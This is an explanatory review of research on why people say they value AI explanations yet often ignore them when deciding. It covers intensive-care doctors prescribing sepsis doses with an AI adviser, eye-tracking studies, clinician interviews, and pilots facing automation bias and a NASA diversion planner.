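# Why people rate AI explanations as valuable yet ignore them when deciding

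## What it means to value an explanation and to use one

Many AI systems that advise people also give reasons for their advice. A hospital system may list the measurements behind a suggested dose, and a chatbot may show several paragraphs of reasoning before its answer. An explanation is anything presented with an AI output as an account of why the system produced it. Clinicians, regulators and AI researchers have asked for explanations, and researchers in the field of explainable AI design them. People are usually expected to read the explanations and make better decisions as a result. But in experiments that record what people look at, click on and decide, their behavior often doesn't match this expectation, even when they say they want explanations.

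### A dose and five reasons

An intensive-care doctor is looking at the computer record of a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The doctor has to choose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that tightens blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The screen also shows the doses an AI system suggests, with a ranked list of five items from the patient's data.

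Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave doctors dose recommendations with explanations. Their system, the AI Clinician, had learned from the records of 17,083 patients. It assigns each new patient to one of 750 groups of similar patients and suggests doses for the group. The explanation lists the five items on which the patient is closest to the group's average. This list gives the doctor a reason to think the patient belongs in the group, but it doesn't explain why patients in that group should get that dose.

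Afterwards, a questionnaire asks the doctor to rate the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. This rating measures stated value, which is how valuable people say an explanation is to them in ratings, interviews or surveys. Revealed use is use that can be observed in behaviour, such as opening the explanation, looking at it, or deciding differently because of it. In the 2023 experiment, the ratings were fairly low and did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. Following advice is an imperfect sign of use, because a doctor who reads the list, finds it absurd and rejects the dose has used the explanation as fully as one who is persuaded by it.

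People can also show that they value an explanation by asking for one. In *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems*, a study of AI dosing for the antibiotic vancomycin, one participant would not change a dose without a warning that overdose was nearly certain, and added, "I'd want to know what that's based on." The request sounds sincere, but it doesn't show what the participant would do with the reasons after seeing them.

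Observed behaviour is also an incomplete measure of how people use explanations. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) interviewed medical staff and teachers about what they would do in response to explanations. It counted 2,190 mental responses, such as thinking of other options or setting a different goal, compared with 200 interactions with the AI system and 270 actions in the outside world, such as phoning a pharmacist. These are people's predictions about themselves, so they belong with measures of stated value. If these predictions are roughly right, a log of clicks will miss much of an explanation's effect.

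### The stages of use

Using an explanation involves several steps, and a person can take one without taking the next. For the doctor with the five reasons, the steps are as follows.

1. The explanation is available. The list is on the screen, or a click away.
2. The doctor opens it, if it needs opening.
3. The doctor looks at it for long enough to read it.
4. The doctor understands it, including the awkward point that it describes the patient's group and not the merits of the dose.
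5. It changes the decision. The doctor prescribes something other than what the AI's dose alone would have led to.
6. It changes the decision for the better.

Consultation means opening and reading an explanation before deciding, whether or not the decision then changes.

Research on computer security warnings provides a precedent for dividing a response into steps. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, split a person's response into noticing the warning, attending to it for long enough, understanding it, knowing what to do, and later remembering and applying that knowledge. People often failed at the first step, and some had never noticed the padlock icon that their browser used to mark a secure connection. Cranor also cautioned that people skip and repeat steps, and the same holds for explanations.

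In several studies, people reached one stage of engaging with an explanation but not the next. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, groups of nurses and physicians could say what a feature-importance display showed and correctly pick out the measurement with an importance of 80%. But the nurses expected that nursing staff would not use the display in daily practice, and participants wondered how anyone would act on it. This evidence about use is the nurses' prediction, not a record of what they did.

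In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had sixteen hospital staff, most of them experienced shift planners, wear eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or declined six AI suggestions for changing a rota. They did this once with short explanations (for instance, that a change would reduce overstaffing) and once without. Participants generally spoke well of the explanations. The median share of their gaze on the panel that held the advice was 23.7% with explanations and 18.8% without. However, they accepted nearly the same number of suggestions, an average of 4.50 with explanations and 4.44 without. The extra attention did not appear to change their decisions, although sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

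A doctor who moves towards the AI's dose may be responding to the number and not to the reasons. Nagendran and colleagues therefore also showed doctors cases with the AI's dose but no list, to separate the effect of the list. It is harder still to tell whether a change improved the decision. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* that nobody knows the best doses of fluid and vasopressor for an individual patient with sepsis. They avoided this problem by making their unsafe recommendations extreme, so they did not test ordinary, debatable doses.

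### Kinds of explanation

The doctor's list is one kind of explanation among several, and they ask very different amounts of reading from people.

| Kind | What the person sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Which inputs pushed the model towards its output, and how strongly | Flu: sneezing and headache count for it, lack of fatigue counts against it |
| Similar cases | Past cases that resemble this one or shaped the output | These three earlier sepsis patients most influenced the suggested dose |
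| Written rationale | Prose that argues for the output | The claim about windmills is false, because it rests on a misrepresented quotation |
| Chain of thought | The step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer, also called a reasoning trace | Blood pressure is still low after two litres of fluid, so consider the vasopressor next |
| Action trace | The log of steps an AI agent took, often with a stated reason for each | Opened the blood results to check kidney function, then searched the dosing guideline |

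Different kinds of explanation answer different questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, matched methods of explanation to the questions users might ask, and found that a list of important features mainly answers "why this prediction?" Someone who wants to know what would have changed the prediction needs a counterfactual, meaning a similar case with a different output, or a change to this case that would have produced one. The sepsis doctor may well care more about that than about the five items. If so, the doctor can understand the list perfectly and still not learn what they wanted to know.

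A simpler problem with long reasoning traces is that people may not read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often did not read explanations in detail. The researchers add, anecdotally, that when they use language models themselves, they tend to notice that a source or reasoning trace is there but pay less attention to its content.

### The hope that people can debug advice

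The argument for showing a system's reasons is that people can then accept its answer when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gave an influential version of this argument and introduced a method called LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting words from a text, and observes how the model's prediction changes. It then fits a short list of weighted features that approximates the model's behaviour near that case. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, LIME lists the symptoms that counted for and against the prediction, and a doctor uses medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction.

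The LIME paper's most persuasive example is a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. Anyone who saw the list of words would stop trusting the program despite its accuracy.

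For a single dangerous recommendation, the argument depends on a chain of events that Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) set out in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. The system gives unsafe advice and shows an explanation. The doctor notices something wrong with the explanation, or finds nothing in it that would justify such odd advice, and so rejects the advice. The intended result is appropriate reliance. Reliance means acting on AI advice, and it is appropriate when people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

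Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that bad advice often comes with plausible reasons, which challenges the assumption that its reasons will look bad. "Low blood pressure", for example, looks like a sensible reason for either a sensible dose or a reckless one. A model can also reach a right answer for a silly reason, and a reader who checks the reasons carefully will then reject good advice. Fok and Weld accept that explanations help engineers find faults in a model, as happened with the newsgroup program. The doctor has a different job, which is to decide about one patient from one list.

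Fok and Weld think explanations improve individual decisions only where they let a person check the answer. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding the path is slow, but a person can quickly trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments and found five in which explanations clearly helped person and AI together to beat either alone. All five allowed this sort of check. They classified the tasks themselves, already knowing the results, so the pattern deserves some caution. A list of features doesn't allow the kind of check the maze does. A doctor who sees "low blood pressure" listed as a reason for a dose can't tell from that whether the dose is right.

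Verification, in the strict sense, means checking an AI output against evidence that does not come from the AI's own account of itself. The walls of the maze are such evidence, and so is the patient's chart. (Fok and Weld use the word more loosely, for any way of establishing whether an answer is correct.)

They also object to the common definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one repays and the other defaults. Under the common definition, the lender was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing could have told the cases apart. They would rather ask whether the person relied on whoever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. That seems a fairer test of a doctor treating sepsis, where good care does not guarantee survival, but it requires knowing how often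 the doctor and the AI are each right.

An explanation can also have the opposite effect from the one claimed in the debugging argument. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself, and the presence of an explanation can itself become the cue. Nagendran and colleagues' 2024 paper cites an experiment with people outside medicine in which AI advice swayed participants more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Those participants may have changed their decisions because an explanation was present, without reading or understanding much of it.

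### When ignoring an explanation is reasonable

Sometimes the person already knows the answer. In Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, one unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaky heart valves and already raised blood pressure. An intensive-care doctor can see that this is wrong without a list of features. Doctors in the study stopped most of the unsafe advice, and those whose gaze the researchers could track looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

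There is a mathematical version of the point. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as something computed from two ingredients, the model's inputs and its prediction. Write *R* for the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could get from a given body of information. They prove that

*R*(inputs, prediction, explanation) = *R*(inputs, prediction).

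An ideal reasoner gains nothing from anything computed from information it already has. If it has all of a model's inputs, this applies to the model's predictions as well as its explanations, yet nobody concludes that doctors should ignore every AI system. An explanation helps by making up for human limits, such as too little time or the inability to see a pattern in forty measurements unaided. It can also help when the person lacks the inputs, as when an AI agent has read documents that its reviewer has not. A doctor who has just examined the patient and studied the chart has less to gain from an explanation.

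People may also skip the explanation and check the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and let them open two source documents for each claim. In early trials, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, so the researchers redesigned the task to draw attention back to the AI. Even then, 64% of the 208 people in the main experiment opened both documents for every claim. They were verifying by the strict definition, and it would be odd to fault those who paid less attention to the AI's explanation.

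Reading an explanation can take the place of checking, so more attention to explanations does not necessarily mean more scrutiny. In Warren and colleagues' study, 83% of participants who got no real explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% or 57% of those who got a written one, depending on the type. The planners in Rollwagen and colleagues' study likewise spent a smaller share of their time looking at the rota itself when explanations were present. Less checking did not appear to harm the fact-checking decisions, since all three groups accepted wrong AI verdicts at broadly similar rates, between 32% and 39%.

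An unread explanation is therefore hard to interpret. One doctor skips the five reasons because the dose is plainly wrong, while another skips them and prescribes the dose without questioning it. An eye tracker would record the same thing for both. To tell them apart, researchers need other evidence, such as whether the doctor went back to the chart and what the doctor meant to prescribe before seeing the AI's dose.

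## Intensive-care doctors prescribing with an AI adviser

In sepsis, too little fluid or vasopressor can leave the organs short of blood, and too much can also do serious harm. Guidelines recommend giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, but they leave room for judgement, and doctors given the same information about the same patient choose very different doses. Because there is no agreed correct dose, researchers measure how far AI advice changes the dose a doctor prescribes and whether doctors reject plainly dangerous advice.

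Most of this research builds on the AI Clinician, a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the best results over a series of decisions. Its developers divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and, for each block, assigned the patient to one of 750 groups and the treatment to one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. The program uses past deaths and survivals to estimate how good each combination is for each group, then recommends the one it rates highest. Old records can't settle whether the recommendation is right, because they show only what happened after the treatments doctors actually gave. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that critics fault the system for often departing from what clinicians at the bedside think best.

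### The same shift with and without reasons

In their 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe for patients whose data appeared on a computer. The doctors had a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each worked through 16 cases, the first four of them for practice. In the other 12, the screen showed one of the following:

- the patient's data alone
- the data and a chart of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same group
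- the data and the AI's doses
- the data, the AI's doses and the list of five items that explained them

Every doctor met all four versions, on different patients. The researchers then compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

With the AI's advice alone, the fluid dose differed from the no-advice dose by an average of 90 ml an hour. With the explanation added, it differed by 85 ml an hour. For the vasopressor, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute in both conditions. So the explanation had no visible effect beyond that of the advice. It also added little time. Doctors spent about 79 seconds on a case with the AI's dose alone and 83 seconds with the explanation, the same as with no advice.

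The 90 ml figure is hard to interpret because it is an absolute difference, so a doctor who moved away from the AI's dose counts the same as one who moved towards it. Doctors also disagree with each other anyway. Seeing other doctors' doses was associated with a difference of 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant, and some of the shift in the AI conditions may also be ordinary disagreement. This problem affects both AI conditions alike, though, and the effect of explanations is tested by comparing those two conditions.

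Afterwards, senior doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 1.97 out of 5 on average, and doctors in training rated it at 2.22. Most of these doctors thought little of the explanations, so they were not praising them and then ignoring them. Some doctors did rate the explanations noticeably higher than others (the standard deviation was about one point), but they followed the explained advice no more closely.

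Several participants said the items on the list did not seem physiologically plausible, which may explain some of the low ratings. Nagendran and colleagues suggest other reasons why the list had so little effect. The AI's suggested dose alone may already have swayed every doctor who was open to persuasion, or doctors facing one demanding case after another may have formed an early habit of using or skipping the list. Data on final doses can't show which of these reasons applied.

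### Higher ratings, similar choices

Sivaraman and colleagues found a gap between what clinicians said about an explanation and what they chose. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer data and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians in the United States, who explained their reasoning as they worked. Each clinician treated four patients. They had no AI advice for the first and a plain-text recommendation for the second. For the third, the recommendation came with a chart of the five variables that most affected which group the AI placed the patient in. For the fourth, they saw five alternative treatments, each with the AI's score and how often other clinicians had used it. The researchers picked cases in which the AI disagreed with common practice.

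On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI's usefulness 0.83 points higher with the chart of variables than with text alone, and they said it did more for their confidence. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with either display, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. Each percentage is based on 24 decisions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Clinicians always saw the plain recommendation before the explained ones, so part of the rise in ratings could come from getting used to the tool.

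The recordings of what clinicians said reveal more than the agreement rate. One clinician saw a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear, among the reasons for a recommendation. The clinician could not see why that would favour fluid over a vasopressor, and went against the AI. Another had planned to restart a vasopressor but switched to fluid after seeing how few colleagues had restarted one in similar cases. Both used the explanation, one to reject the advice and the other to accept it, but such cases can cancel out in an average agreement rate.

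Half of the clinicians treated the advice as negotiable. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, or agree with the plan but delay part of it for an hour or two. The chart of variables was little help with this because, although it could affect how much weight a clinician gave to the whole recommendation, it did not show whether the fluid part was sounder than the vasopressor part. Seven other clinicians never let the AI influence a decision, and in three of their 21 decisions with AI advice they did not mention it.

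### Where doctors looked

Neither prescriptions nor ratings show whether a doctor read the explanation. To get closer to finding out, Festor and colleagues, the group that ran the 2023 experiment, set up a simulated intensive-care ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors worked through six cases. The doctor examined the patient and prescribed both drugs. Then the AI's doses appeared on a large screen beside the bed, and the doctor confirmed or changed the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

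Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. The researchers had made up all six, but told the doctors that the system had done well in tests on past records.

Each recommendation came with four explanations at once:

- a sentence on how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying soon
- the five most important features
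- the three past patients who had most influenced the advice

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, but these produced usable data for only 19 of the 38, a more junior group than the full sample. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where these 19 looked by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. In the table, the decision figures come from all 38 doctors and the gaze figures from the 19.

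| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the AI's dose | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Average change in vasopressor dose | 0.01 mcg/kg/min | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |
| Average fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |

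If doctors use explanations to catch bad advice, they should study them harder when the advice is bad. They did look at the whole screen 37% more, but Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of that increase to the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, which was not statistically significant, though the researchers warn that they had too few participants to detect a difference there. That rise is about 25%, not very far below the rise for the whole screen. The result is compatible with anything from no extra reading of the explanations to a fair amount of it.

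The doctors looked at each explanation 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as expected by chance, given how much of their view it filled. They also rated the explanations highly overall, at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The 2023 ratings were less favourable, but it isn't clear why, because the explanations, setting and scale were all different. But for each of the four explanations, there was no correlation between a doctor's rating and how often that doctor looked at it.

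Doctors rated the explanation that described three past patients lowest by a wide margin, at 1.4, yet it drew the most gaze for its size. The list of features drew the least. The past patients were presented as text and the features as a graphic. Text takes longer to read, so gaze partly reflects the effort an explanation requires. A doctor may have read about the past patients carefully and found them useless.

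For a given patient, the explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this to keep the number of conditions manageable, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. A doctor could still notice that the reasons did not justify such an extreme dose, but none of the reasons was itself a sign of the error. The experiment therefore tested whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but it could not show how well they would catch errors if the explanations exposed them.

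### What doctors used to reject bad advice

Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The 92% includes cases in which the doctor did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to its rejection. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses themselves, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 29%. They would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for a senior opinion.

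The doctors rejected most of the unsafe advice, apparently without much help from the explanations. Those with usable gaze data also looked at the chart, the monitor and the mannequin no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

The doctors probably relied on a judgement they had already made. Each had examined the patient and settled on two doses before the AI's numbers appeared. One patient had just had surgery for a perforated bowel and needed more and more vasopressor to keep his blood pressure up, and the unsafe advice was to stop the drug completely. That error was obvious without a list of reasons, as it was for the patient with leaky heart valves. The researchers did not record what the doctors were thinking, so this is an inference, but the order of events supports it.

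The clinicians who thought aloud for Sivaraman and colleagues give it some support. Those who ignored the AI usually had firm views about the patient before they considered its advice, and when they discussed the advice, they criticised it on the basis of those views. Others compared the advice with the guidelines. One said of a recommendation to start with vasopressors, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Eleven of the 24 described verification in the strict sense, saying that a sensible next step would be a bedside test, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds. One said they would use such a test to settle a disagreement with the AI about fluid.

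In the simulated ward, doctors did most of that checking before the advice arrived. This protection depends on the doctor forming a view first. A hospital could install a tool that displays its dose as soon as the doctor opens the record, and a tired doctor might then start from the AI's number. The 2023 experiment did show doctors the AI's doses alongside the patient's data, but it included no deliberately unsafe advice, so it didn't test how many dangerous doses doctors would accept when they see the AI's number from the start.

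Doctors who rejected a recommendation may still have been influenced by it. After unsafe advice, their own vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, eight times the shift after safe advice. Unsafe advice was further from what doctors would normally give, so moving even a small part of the way towards it could change the dose substantially. The doctors whose doses shifted most after unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which is reassuring if a senior colleague is available.

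Festor and colleagues also tested whether a person could persuade the doctors. Each doctor saw two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the AI's dose. In 36 of 38 cases the doctor's decision stayed the same. In the other two, junior doctors who had meant to stop a dangerous dose agreed to allow it. Spoken arguments for the advice had little more effect than written ones, at least when the advice was this extreme.

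### What clinicians say they want

In interviews, clinicians generally favour explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, and expected junior staff to need them more than senior staff. None had used an AI-driven decision tool at work, so they were describing how they expected to behave.

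Their detailed answers fit the experiments better than their general enthusiasm does. Seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would always take a warning seriously, "even if the explanation's not that great", because the staff would find out what was wrong with the patient anyway. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most for initial trust, and that people need them less as they get to know a tool and see that it works.

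The researchers also showed participants two explanations of the same correct warning, produced by different methods. In one case, the first explanation listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as the main factor, and the second left it out. Participants did not mind such disagreements much as long as the warning was right and the factors made clinical sense. This is reasonable for an alert, since they would go to the bedside either way. But it also suggests that the particular reasons would have had little influence on what they did next.

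Unlike an alert, a dose recommendation proposes the treatment itself. One senior doctor trusted the tool to list which patients to see first, but not to decide "what dose of drug to use". This doctor's tolerance of poor explanations may not extend to prescribing.

Interviews outside intensive care point in a similar direction. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), a study about patients with several long-term conditions, nine of 20 clinicians said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if the tool explained its rationale. Sixteen said clinicians would not use the tool without a simple interface that worked smoothly with their existing records. A family doctor among them warned against "constant clicks". An explanation that takes an extra click to open would provide the rationale some clinicians wanted but make the tool less simple to use.

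Heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) strongly supported charts made with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. One said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is," and asked for an explanation. Another was pleased that the top item in the chart was the blood test they would have guessed. People can sincerely welcome a chart that only confirms what they already think, but nobody should expect such a chart to change their decision.

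### Records from tools in use

Simulations and interviews don't show what clinicians do on an ordinary working day. Tools in daily use could log this, but few figures have been published. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review of 50 studies, found that only six reported how often clinicians used the tool (45% to 89% of eligible cases) and four reported how often they overrode its alerts (12% to 38%). *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites much higher figures for clinical alerts in general, from earlier research in which staff ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of them. All these figures cover alerts and tools as a whole and don't show how often anyone opened an explanation.

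The most informative record comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to review a clinician's decisions during a visit and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem. For *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda tracked how often clinicians finished a visit without resolving a red alert. In a comparison group, the tool ran but hid its alerts, so Penda could count how many those clinicians would have seen.

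In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer of them red than those who could not. Penda's reviewers judged the alerts to be generally of high quality, so poor advice did not seem to be the main reason for the small difference. After Penda coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, the share of alerts left red fell substantially. Several things changed at once, and the record doesn't show which of them worked or whether clinicians read the alerts more closely afterwards. Many clinicians were surprised by the comparison, so they might have given misleading answers if asked beforehand how much they used the tool.

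## Pilots responding to a fire warning and a diversion recommendation

The doctors in the simulated ward examined the patient before they saw the AI's doses. Pilots often see the automated advice first, then decide whether to look for other evidence before acting on it. Researchers working with NASA have studied this decision since the 1990s. Their early experiments used warnings and instructions without reasons, and later ones added explanations.

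### A fire message without a fire

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which display most flight information on computer screens, through simulated flights. They looked for omission errors, in which a pilot misses a problem because the automation did not announce it, and commission errors, in which a pilot follows an automated message without checking it or despite evidence against it.

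The best-known commission error involved a false engine fire warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the pilots received a reminder that five other indicators could help them diagnose an engine fire. In flight, the aircraft's alerting system falsely announced a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

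This experiment examined how pilots check a warning, rather than how they read an explanation. The message came without reasons, and the questionnaire did not ask pilots how much they would value any. The pilots endorsed a rule of verifying warnings that nearly all of them had just broken. The experiment therefore shows a gap between the evidence people say they would require and the evidence they act on.

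Part of that gap may arise because pilots answering a questionnaire have time to think about what a careful person would do, while pilots flying an aircraft may not. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes a later study in which pilots diagnosed problems from cockpit information. When the information conflicted, they took longer and double-checked more. But when they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. The pilots in the fire experiment may have believed in their rule but failed to apply it because they were in a hurry.

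Some of them did not realise they had broken it. When they explained the shutdown, pilots "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire, none of which had been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and reports it from both the original experiment and a later one. In her view, experience can make the problem worse, because experienced pilots know what should accompany a fire warning and may see what they expect to see.

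Phantom memory makes people's accounts of their decisions hard to rely on. If researchers had only interviewed these pilots, they might have concluded that the pilots checked the other indicators and found a fire. Someone who says they read an AI system's reasons could also be misremembering, and recalling what they usually do or what a sensible person would have done.

Pilots who reported feeling more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The way pilots receive information may also matter. In a separate experiment mentioned by Aviation Today, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

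### Students who knew their gauges were right

A pilot in a real cockpit may have good reason to trust an alert over a gauge, since gauges can fail. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes experiments that ruled out this reason. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

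Skitka told this half of the students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed alert six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students could catch a wrong instruction just by looking at another quarter of the same screen. On average, they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

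Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce. Students without an aid missed only 0.18 of them, so the events were easy enough to notice. The aid still improved performance overall, with students who had it responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. Following the aid without checking meant making a poor decision on a few events but saving effort on many others.

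The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, so overestimating its accuracy was not why they followed it. But those who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions, as did those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task. In this experiment, then, what people said about the aid was somewhat related to how much they relied on it. They relied on it even in cases where a glance at the gauges would have shown that it was wrong.

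In a second experiment, Skitka tried several ways of getting people to check the aid's instructions. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction. They also received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the instructions, others that they must, and a third group also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes.

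Only that last kind of training reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.31 for students whose training said they must check and 3.84 for those whose training said they could. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" made a difference. The training did not help with events that the aid failed to announce.

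The pilots' behaviour in the fire experiment shows that professional experience doesn't remove the problem seen in laboratory students, who have far less experience and less at stake than airline crews. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which the problem also persisted among two-pilot crews. If people often ignore a reliable gauge that they could check at a glance, it would be unwise to assume that they will read a paragraph of reasons just because it is on the screen.

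### A planner with three levels of explanation

NASA later tested explanations directly with the Emergency Landing Planner, a system that helps pilots choose where to divert when they can't reach their destination, for example because of bad weather or damage to the aircraft. It estimates the risks of flying to each available runway, approaching it and landing there, and recommends the safest option.

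*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier simulation of a planner that gave pilots a ranked list of options. Pilots said they preferred to have the planner in every scenario, and in very poor weather it generally led to quicker and better decisions. But many favoured long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and winds, and those who chose a worse option to get a longer runway tended to crash fatally. The researchers suspected that these pilots would have chosen differently if the display had also shown them the risk.

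Ho and colleagues therefore showed 12 commercial pilots recommendations with different amounts of explanation in a simple simulation, and the pilots' trust in the planner varied with the amount. In 2016, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues followed with a more realistic experiment, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, which also recorded behaviour. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 hours of flying experience, played a ground operator who supports several aircraft at once. In each of six scenarios, each pilot had to find landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure, for a total of 432 decisions.

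The planner's recommendation appeared in a window on the screen, in one of three versions:

- The basic version gave the airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance.
- The second version added the probability of landing successfully at the first attempt, for instance 55%.
- The third version added written reasons for that estimate, covering the route, the approach and the landing.

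A failed first attempt means the pilots break off the approach and go around again, so a 55% chance of success is worrying but does not imply a 45% chance of a crash. In every version, pilots could open menus to see the information the planner had used, including the airport's weather broadcast and runway approach charts.

Each scenario contained three low-risk aircraft, whose best option had at least an 80% chance of success, and three high-risk aircraft, whose best option had a 40% to 65% chance. The researchers logged whether pilots opened the weather or charts for the recommended airport, which they called verification. This is also verification in the strict sense, because the weather broadcast and charts do not come from the planner. The researchers also logged whether pilots explored other airports by opening the weather there or asking the planner to evaluate them.

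| Share of decisions | Recommendation only | Probability shown, with or without written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the recommended airport, low-risk aircraft | about 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the recommended airport, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Explored other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Explored other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

### What the number did and the reasons did not

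Pilots checked recommendations much less once they could see the probability, but only for low-risk aircraft. With the basic display, they explored other airports about equally often for low-risk and high-risk aircraft, so the raw information had apparently not led them to search more when the danger was greater. When the display showed the probability, they explored half as often for low-risk aircraft and as often as before for high-risk ones.

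A success probability explains very little, because it gives the estimate behind the planner's choice but no reason to believe that estimate. Yet the pilots clearly consulted it and acted differently because of it. The experiments with intensive-care doctors could not show that much for a list of features. The probability also helped the pilots decide, for each aircraft, whether to spend more of their limited time on it.

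The written reasons added almost nothing to this effect. Pilots checked and explored at nearly the same rates whether they saw the reasons or only the probability, and Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons "played little or no role" in these decisions. Yet pilots' average trust in the planner was highest when they saw the reasons and lowest with the basic display. The reasons appear to have made pilots trust the planner more without changing how they worked with it.

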